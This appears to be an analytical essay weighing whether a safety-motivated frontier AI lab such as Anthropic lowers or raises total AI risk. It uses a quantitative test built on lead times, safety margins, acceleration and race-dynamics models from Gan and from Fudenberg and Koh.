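Companies have held the top of Epoch's index for much longer than individual models have, according to the scores Epoch AI published. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the median model led for about seven weeks, but OpenAI has often replaced its own model at the top, so that figure is weaker evidence against a company's lasting lead than it seems.

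| Company with the highest score | From | Until | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 31 March 2025 | 200 |
| Google | 31 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 216 |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | 11 December 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 9 June 2026 | 180 |

The last row ends with the release of Claude Fable 5, which took the lead in some editions of the index and narrowly missed it in others. (The table omits 5 February 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI released top models on the same day.) OpenAI led for about 94 percent of these 21 months, so one company can stay ahead for a long time, but Anthropic has not yet done so.

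OpenAI led for a long time, but by a small margin. When it released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April 2026, Anthropic's best released model was five points behind, or a little over four months at the recent pace. Claude Fable 5 cut the gap to 0.3 points 47 days later. But Anthropic had had its Mythos models since February, so the four-month lead may never have existed. Epoch's margins of error for the two April models also overlap.

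According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have been further behind, by an average of seven months since 2023 and never by less than four. The fictional scenario *AI 2027* assumes that the leading company's rivals are three to nine months behind. That gap is plausible for Chinese companies but seems too large for OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The power to stop others

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a slight lead in AI probably wouldn't be enough to dominate anyone. If we number levels of AI capability, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29. Military strength also depends on having large numbers of weapons such as drones, and better software doesn't quickly produce the factories needed to make them.

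Rivals can also respond. A state that steals a model catches up at once, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that AI companies will soon be able to prevent such theft. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) adds that if other states realise early that a project will give its owner a decisive military advantage, they can interfere with it, perhaps by sabotaging or even bombing a data centre. And if AI spreads gradually through many economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the leading state might never gain such an advantage.

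Rapid self-improvement would also make it harder for the leading lab to control its own system. Anthropic acknowledges that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of losing control. So the process most likely to give a lab a decisive lead is also one of the most likely to cause a catastrophe once the lab has that lead.

A private company also has no legal power to close a competitor, so it would have to persuade a government to act or use its AI to attack other companies. If it persuaded a government, the outcome would depend on that government as well as on the lab, which is closer to the third picture. A successful attack would fit the first picture, but few people would call a lab careful if it planned one.

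The first picture could still be right, since the feedback is getting stronger, and once it is strong enough, a lead of a few months might matter enormously. But a lab that relies on q × m needs a fast loop, a lead that survives theft and copying, continued control of its system, and some way to stop everyone else. If any of these is missing, more of its case must rest on s.

### Did safety policies spread from Anthropic?

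The most familiar example of s is the spread of written safety policies. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), OpenAI and Google DeepMind had released their own before sixteen companies promised to do the same at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Four more companies later made the same promise, and by March 2025 twelve had published policies.

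The order of events fits the "race to the top", but it would look the same if Anthropic had simply been the first to adopt an idea that was already spreading. METR says it introduced the idea in 2023, though it has an interest in the credit too. OpenAI and Google DeepMind could have taken the idea directly from METR, which could also explain why the three policies resemble each other. For companies that published after Seoul, their promise to governments is at least as obvious a cause as Anthropic's example. Even that promise had limited effect, since at least eight of the twenty companies that made it still had no published policy in March 2025.

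Better evidence would come from inside the other companies. A memo might show that OpenAI wrote its policy because recruits kept mentioning Anthropic's, or a former employee might describe managers who rejected METR's idea until Anthropic adopted it. Amodei's story about recruits is evidence of this kind, though too vague to check. Evidence that a rival had copied a detail found only in Anthropic's policy would also help.

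Anthropic may deserve part of the credit even if METR had the idea. Rivals could dismiss a non-profit's proposal as impractical, but that was harder once a competitor had adopted it and was still selling models. A lab has to be a serious competitor to have this kind of influence, but it doesn't have to be the leader. Anthropic published its policy while GPT-4 still led Epoch's index. Olson quotes Amodei as wanting Anthropic to become "the preeminent company" so that it can "pull the ecosystem along with us", but if the policies did spread because of Anthropic, its best-known success came before it was preeminent.

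The policies reduce risk only if they change what companies do. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all since weakened theirs, and all four policies have included a clause that relaxes the rules in response to what rivals do.

Anthropic's exception dates from 2023 and OpenAI's from April 2025. Anyone who credits Anthropic with the spread of the policies because it went first should also blame it for the spread of the exceptions. The evidence that Anthropic influenced the other companies is equally weak in both cases. Competition could have led all four companies to want the same exception. Anthropic made its biggest change in February 2026, ten months after OpenAI added its exception, so by then Anthropic may have been following OpenAI.

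Weak safeguards may also spread more easily than strong ones, because several of these clauses let a company weaken its own safeguards when a rival's are weak. But OpenAI's strong safeguards don't oblige Meta to do anything, and Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors applies only if all of them are careful. If policies spread mainly through these clauses, s could eventually become negative, even if Anthropic's example was good for the industry in 2023.

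### Spending a lead

A lab that is four months ahead of its nearest rival can stop making its systems more capable for three months, use the time for safety research, and still be in front. Labs that are behind don't have this option. The table uses invented numbers to show when such a pause works. The leading lab's system carries a 20 percent risk and the rival's 25 percent, and a three-month pause lowers the leading lab's risk to 14 percent.

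| Lab's position | Chance of finishing first without a pause | Chance with a pause | Expected risk without a pause | Expected risk with a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well ahead | 80 percent | 50 percent | 21 percent | 19.5 percent |
| Level with its rival | 50 percent | 10 percent | 22.5 percent | 23.9 percent |

The lab that is well ahead lowers total risk by pausing, even though it gives up much of its lead, but the lab that is level with its rival raises total risk by pausing, because it mostly hands the decisive system to a less careful company. These figures assume that safety counts only in the lab that builds the decisive system, and that the rival neither slows down nor learns anything from the pause. If any lab can cause the catastrophe, one lab's pause doesn't remove the danger from the others, so its main value is in persuading them to pause too.

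Gaining a lead can also add risk. With the values used earlier, six months of early acceleration would add 0.9 points of risk, at 0.15 points a month, while a three-month pause late in the race would remove six, at two points a month. If the lab has only a 30 percent chance of being far enough ahead when it matters, and only a 50 percent chance of then pausing, the expected reduction is 0.3 × 0.5 × 6, or 0.9 points, which just offsets the added risk. If the lab would never pause, the reduction is zero and the acceleration achieves nothing except a higher q.

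Anthropic made real sacrifices when it held back the first Claude and later its Mythos models, but delaying a release doesn't pause development, because a lab can use an unreleased model to help build the next one. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic postponed a training run by six weeks, which is closer to a pause, though a short one.

A lab may also become less willing to pause as the stakes rise. Suppose the lab that is well ahead believes its rival's system would carry a 60 percent risk instead of 25 percent. By its own calculation, the same pause would then raise the expected risk from 28 percent to 37 percent. So the more a lab distrusts its rivals, the more reason it has to seek a lead, but the less reason it has to use that lead to pause. Anthropic's current promise to delay doesn't remove this problem, because it lapses when Anthropic no longer believes its lead is significant.

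## Running the whole test with numbers

Suppose a safety-motivated lab has a one in four chance of building the decisive system in a rival's place (q = 0.25), and its system would carry 10 percentage points less risk (m = 10). The lab's care then removes 2.5 points of risk. Its influence on others (s) and the danger of its extra systems (e) are set to zero for now. If each lost month adds half a point, the lab breaks even at five months of acceleration. If each adds 2.2 points, as in Gan's most dangerous scenario, it breaks even at about 1.1 months.

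These inputs are illustrative, as are those below unless they come from a named model. A margin of 10 points is generous to the lab. If we instead use the 3.1 points from the earlier weighted average of possible replacements, the benefit is under 0.8 points. At 2.2 points a month, about 11 days of acceleration would cancel that benefit.

### Which inputs change the answer

In the middle case, the lab brings dangerous systems forward by three months, and each month adds half a point of risk. The lab therefore adds 1.5 points and removes 2.5, which lowers total risk by one point. The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their middle values. A plus sign means the lab lowers total risk.

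| Input | Middle value | Unfavourable value | Result | Favourable value | Result | Sign changes at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q, chance of taking the rival's place | 0.25 | 0.05 | −1.0 | 0.5 | +3.5 | 0.15 |
| m, safety margin | 10 points | 2 points | −1.0 | 14 points | +2.0 | 6 points |
| s, influence on others | 0 | −0.5 points | +0.5 | 2 points | +3.0 | −1 point |
| a, acceleration | 3 months | 12 months | −3.5 | 0 | +2.5 | 5 months |
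| v, value of a month | 0.5 points | 2.2 points | −4.1 | 0.1 points | +2.2 | 0.83 points |
| e, danger of extra systems | 0 | 2.6 points | −1.6 | 0 | +1.0 | 1 point |

Five of the six inputs can turn the benefit into a harm. Influence doesn't, but only because the table stops at minus half a point. If Anthropic's reputation led others to take one more point of risk, that would cancel the benefit. The value of a month has the largest effect on the result, though Anthropic's conduct has little effect on that value.

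The lab lowers total risk by 9 points if every input takes its favourable value, and raises it by about 29 points if every input takes its unfavourable value. The 29-point figure is partly an artefact of treating related inputs as independent. A lab that sped up AI by a whole year probably did much of it early, when losing a month added little risk. At the 0.15 points per early month used above, twelve months add only 1.8 points, and the lab in the middle case would still lower total risk slightly. A lab that almost certainly took a rival's place also can't have added a whole extra lab's danger, so a high q tends to go with a low e.

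Someone who is unsure about an input should use its average, not its most likely value. Suppose there is a three in four chance that the lab sped up AI by one month and a one in four chance that it sped it up by 18 months. If each month adds half a point of risk, the lab probably lowers total risk by two points, but it could instead raise it by 6.5 points, which makes its average effect slightly harmful. Starting the lab could therefore be a mistake even if the founder is right that it will probably help.

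### Founding a lab and keeping it going

The decisions to found a lab, to keep it going, and to close or slow it need different calculations, and past acceleration counts only in the decision to found it. Suppose the lab in the middle case also sped up AI by ten months in its early years, and each of those months added 0.15 points of risk. Founding the lab then added three points, 1.5 from those ten months and 1.5 from the three months of acceleration still to come. Its care removes only 2.5 points, so founding it raised total risk by half a point.

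Nobody can recover the early months now. From now on, the lab removes 2.5 points of risk and adds 1.5, so continuing its work leaves risk one point lower than if that work simply stopped. Its history is still useful evidence, because if its past releases made rivals hurry, its future ones probably will too.

The calculation for keeping the lab going also changes over time. If dangerous systems are now so close that each month adds 2.2 points, the three months ahead would add 6.6, and the lab would do more harm than good from here on. That could be true even if its founders reasonably expected a lower figure. But a company that has reached the frontier has a better chance of building the decisive system than seven people with no trained model had in 2021, so q is probably higher today.

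In the LessWrong discussion *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*, one early investor in Anthropic imagined a world in which he had declined to invest and didn't see it "being obviously better", though he allowed that the difference might not have appeared yet. That is a modest defence of one investment, and it doesn't bear on whether the company should train its next model.

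### Where a closing lab's resources would go

A lab that closes releases staff, chips and contracts that other companies want.

Anthropic has agreed to pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes on his blog thezvi, and it can't cancel most of these deals. The total includes $111 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $31 billion for Microsoft. Mowshowitz puts the company's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic will also pay SpaceX, which owns xAI, up to $120.5 billion under agreements that run into 2029.

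Google and SpaceX's xAI compete with Anthropic at or near the frontier. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic told investors that major cloud providers compete with it through their own models. If Anthropic closed, much of its computing power would therefore return to companies that could use it to build rival systems or rent it to OpenAI.

Anthropic could try to prevent this by paying for the chips and using them only for safety research. The $450 billion comes to between $45 billion and $64 billion a year, and the company held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Without any revenue, that cash would last two or three years, or longer with the money from its share sale. Shareholders would surely object. A milder slowdown is risky too, because customers pay mostly for what they use while many of the company's costs are fixed. Anthropic warned investors that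 slower-than-expected growth could increase the risk of default.

The staff are harder to predict. Capability researchers would probably get offers from OpenAI and Google within days. Safety researchers might go with them or leave the industry, and employees with valuable shares could afford to take lower pay.

Whether closing the lab lowers total risk can depend on where its resources go. Suppose the lab would speed up AI by three more months, each adding 2.2 points of risk, and its care would remove 2.5 points. If nobody else used its resources, closing would lower total risk by 4.1 points. If rivals used them to speed up AI by two months, closing would save only one month and raise total risk by 0.3 points. If the shock of closure then led to a law that slowed everyone by a month, the net effect of closing would be to lower total risk by 1.9 points.

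### What one lab's restraint achieves

Gan calculates what happens when one of three racing labs cuts its capability research and its rivals respond as they like. The chance of catastrophe is 75 percent when all three labs spend 50 percent of their computing power on capability research.

| Share that the restrained lab spends | Share that each rival then spends | Risk if only one lab slows | Risk if a rule holds all three to that share |
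|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 percent | 35 percent | 57 percent | 6 percent |
| 5 percent | 44 percent | 65 percent | 40 percent |
| 10 percent | 46 percent | 68 percent | 52 percent |

Limiting one lab achieves between 27 and 30 percent of what the same limit achieves when it binds every lab. This is a strong argument for a common rule, but a fall in risk from 75 to 57 percent would still be very large. Most of that fall comes from the restrained lab. If its rivals had carried on at 50 percent, the risk would still have fallen to about 61 percent, because one of the three sources of danger had nearly stopped.

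The calculation assumes that all the labs are equally careful, so the world loses nothing when one of them stops and falls behind. It also leaves out the commercial loss to the lab that stops. By Gan's formulas, the lab in the first row would finish about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the commercial prize would fall from one in three to about 1 percent. If its chance of building the decisive system fell by the same amount, the world would lose about three points of the benefit from a 10-point safety margin, far less than 18.

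The model's more important omission is that rivals can't take over the restrained lab's chips, staff or customers. If they took over all of its work, the whole 18-point benefit could disappear.

The rivals' response is also sensitive to the size of the prize. When one of three labs slows slightly, the other two slow too if the prize for winning is worth more than three times what each lab keeps regardless of who wins, and they speed up if it is worth less. In Gan's main setting, the prize is worth exactly three times that amount, and the rivals slow down only if the first lab slows by more.

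In June, Anthropic spoke in favour of slower development on the condition that global peers agreed and someone could enforce the agreement, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the company won't slow down on its own. Gan's results support Anthropic's preference for a common rule, but not the stronger claim that acting alone is pointless, which depends on rivals filling most of the gap.

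A voluntary pledge to go slowly would be a poor substitute for a rule. In the model, it wouldn't hold because each lab would gain by speeding up again, secretly or openly. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic and five other companies signed in September 2026, covers safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed. Even if it led every lab to raise its safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, Gan finds that the labs would race harder and the risk would fall only to 54 percent. With the same safety research and a common limit on speed, the risk would be 4 percent.

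Even a common rule has limited effect if a rival doesn't follow it. In his paper on risk ceilings, Gan cites an AI Futures Project estimate that such a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leaders halted.

Suppose a six-week postponement like Anthropic's lowers the lab's q from 0.25 to 0.23. With a 10-point margin, that adds 0.2 points of risk. If each month of industry-wide delay lowers risk by half a point, the postponement offsets this increase by delaying dangerous systems across the industry by 12 days. At 2.2 points a month, three days are enough.

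### When a leader would pause

Companies might also slow down without a rule if each one fears the disaster enough. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). A safety threshold, the level of capability that society can handle safely, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Each firm's profits grow at the rate α as its own capability rises, and shrink at the rate β as its rival's does.

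The outcome depends on what Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would hurt the firms as much as the changing hazard they would face if they raced from the threshold.

| Effective hazard | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not lasting restraint by both |
| Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Either racing or restraint, depending on what each expects of the other |
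| Above (1 − g)α | Restraint, but not constant racing |

For example, if α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1.

Under the restrained strategy, the firm that is behind keeps racing. The leader may race a little further, then pauses until either the safety threshold or its rival catches up. If the rival catches up first, both firms wait for the threshold and then advance with it. If the threshold catches up first, the leader advances only as fast as the threshold does while the rival closes the gap.

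The leader pauses only if safety isn't too far behind capabilities. Otherwise it keeps racing, because waiting would mean giving up too much growth and its existing systems would stay dangerous throughout the pause. A leader may therefore be least willing to stop when its systems are furthest beyond what anyone can control.

In the middle range, slowing down can also be a mistake if the rival will never do the same. In one worked example with an effective hazard of 0.9, a leader that lets such a rival catch up and then resumes racing earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit. A leader that never slows earns 0.3448, only about 1.5 percent more. The firms in the model care only about their own profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if they counted the harm to society. A lab that puts safety first should accept a loss that small, and refusing would be evidence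 that its motives are mostly commercial.

Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. Suppose firms see a rival's progress only when it releases a model, four months after building it. With g at one half, a firm that secretly raced would gain a lead worth two months of full-speed work before its rival could respond. In the middle range, restraint therefore lasts only if the delay before rivals find out is short enough. Outside evaluators working inside the labs could shorten that delay by reporting progress before a release, so they might affect the speed of the race as well as the quality of safety work.

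The model assumes that everyone knows where the safety threshold is and that it rises whatever the firms do. It also has only two firms, which are equally careful. Its conditions are most useful for judging when a leader's offer to slow down is believable, and we can't use them to work out which of the three ranges the real companies are in.

### Who should make the estimates

Anthropic's founders, shareholders and employees gain if the company seems to lower risk. CBS News observed that the company's value depends on the continued spread of a technology that its own developers say could do worldwide harm. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has to balance shareholders' interests with its public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this could lead some investors to value the stock less. But even leaders who sincerely pursue that purpose can use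 a value of q or v that suits the company.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust offers limited protection against this bias because the founders and employees together can overrule it. Employees have special votes, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. This gives more say to people who will keep less of the money, but the causes they support still gain when the share price rises.

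Critics have commitments that can bias them too. A campaigner who has spent years accusing Anthropic of doing harm would lose standing by concluding that it does good. Someone who already believes that nobody can make superhuman AI safe will set m near zero before looking at any company's record. The opinions of friends and colleagues can bias people on both sides, even those with no money at stake.

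A dispute about how much Claude speeds up research shows that outside researchers can correct some of this. Anthropic estimated that its models would have to raise productivity about ten times more than they had to double its overall rate of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that such an increase, roughly fortyfold, would make progress much more than twice as fast.

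The size of this speedup could decide the result of the test. If Anthropic's research sets the pace and goes 1.2 times as fast for a year, the year yields 2.4 extra months of progress. If it goes twice as fast, the year yields 12. At half a point of risk per month, the added risk is 1.2 points in the first case and 6 in the second, compared with a benefit of 2.5 points in the opening example. The Redwood researcher thinks measuring the speedup better would be hard but possible.

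Outsiders can't run the whole test with numbers without the company's data. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, Anthropic has said that about 6 percent of the computing power for its AI research went to safety in a sample week in July, but its draft prospectus gave no figure for safety spending. One week chosen by the company is weak evidence of how much a month of its work contributes to safety.

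Before a major Claude release, Anthropic and its critics could each write down when they expect rivals to release their next models and what result would change their minds. If OpenAI then released its model a month earlier than anyone had predicted, that would be some evidence of acceleration. It wouldn't prove that Claude was responsible, but neither side could reinterpret the result afterwards to suit itself.

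Independent forecasters could estimate the same quantities. Before anyone relied on their estimates of the world without Anthropic, they could build a track record on questions with clear answers, such as release dates or whether a rival adopts a particular safeguard. A good record on release dates would still be only modest evidence that they can judge the chance of extinction.

Assessors could also avoid estimating that alternative world. The AI Futures Project proposes a cap on each company's risk, and assessors would need to study only that company to apply it. Gan reports that the project's example is a cap of 1 percent a month. A company that stayed at exactly that level for 18 months would have about a 17 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, so the level of the cap matters as much as the assessors' independence.

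Society could also require anyone who wants to start a frontier lab to show that its expected benefit is, say, at least twice the risk it would add. In the opening example, where each month of acceleration adds half a point of risk, the permitted acceleration would fall from five months to two and a half. The margin would allow for founders who overestimate how careful they are. This requirement would be a big change for investors. The early Anthropic backer wrote that outside AI, people very rarely worry that a start-up might do more harm than good.

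Requiring only new entrants to justify themselves protects the companies already in the race, which may be more dangerous and have never met the same standard. This rule also gives less guidance about an existing lab, because both keeping it open and closing it could raise total risk. A fairer rule would require every frontier company to justify its next major training run.

### Using the test when the ranges are wide

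The best argument for using the test is that people have to make these decisions anyway. Founders, investors and employees who refuse to estimate q or v still act as if they had chosen some value. Writing the values down can show them that two of their beliefs conflict. Amodei, for example, thinks that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If one extra year reduces it by 12 points, each month is worth one point, and two and a half months of acceleration would cancel a lab's 2.5-point benefit. Anyone who shares his view and defends such a lab has to argue that it sped up AI by less than that, or that its benefits are larger.

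The test also shows which facts are worth looking for. In the middle case, the value of a month is worth finding out, because the lab lowers risk if a month is worth half a point and raises it if a month is worth one point. Learning whether the safety margin is 8 or 12 points wouldn't change the sign of the result.

An interested party can reach almost any answer without making an obviously unreasonable assumption, which is the argument against treating the test as permission. If a founder starts from the middle case and shifts q, m, a and v by a quarter in the lab's favour, the benefit rises from one point to about three. A critic who shifts the same inputs by a quarter in the other direction finds that the lab raises risk by almost a point. Nobody could easily show that either was being dishonest.

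For that reason, a positive result from the lab's own founders should carry little weight. They can still use the test to find out which assumptions their case depends on, and to drop the project if even their own favourable numbers don't support it. A regulator could ask them to publish those numbers and the evidence that would change them, and refuse to rely on any benefit that outsiders can't check.
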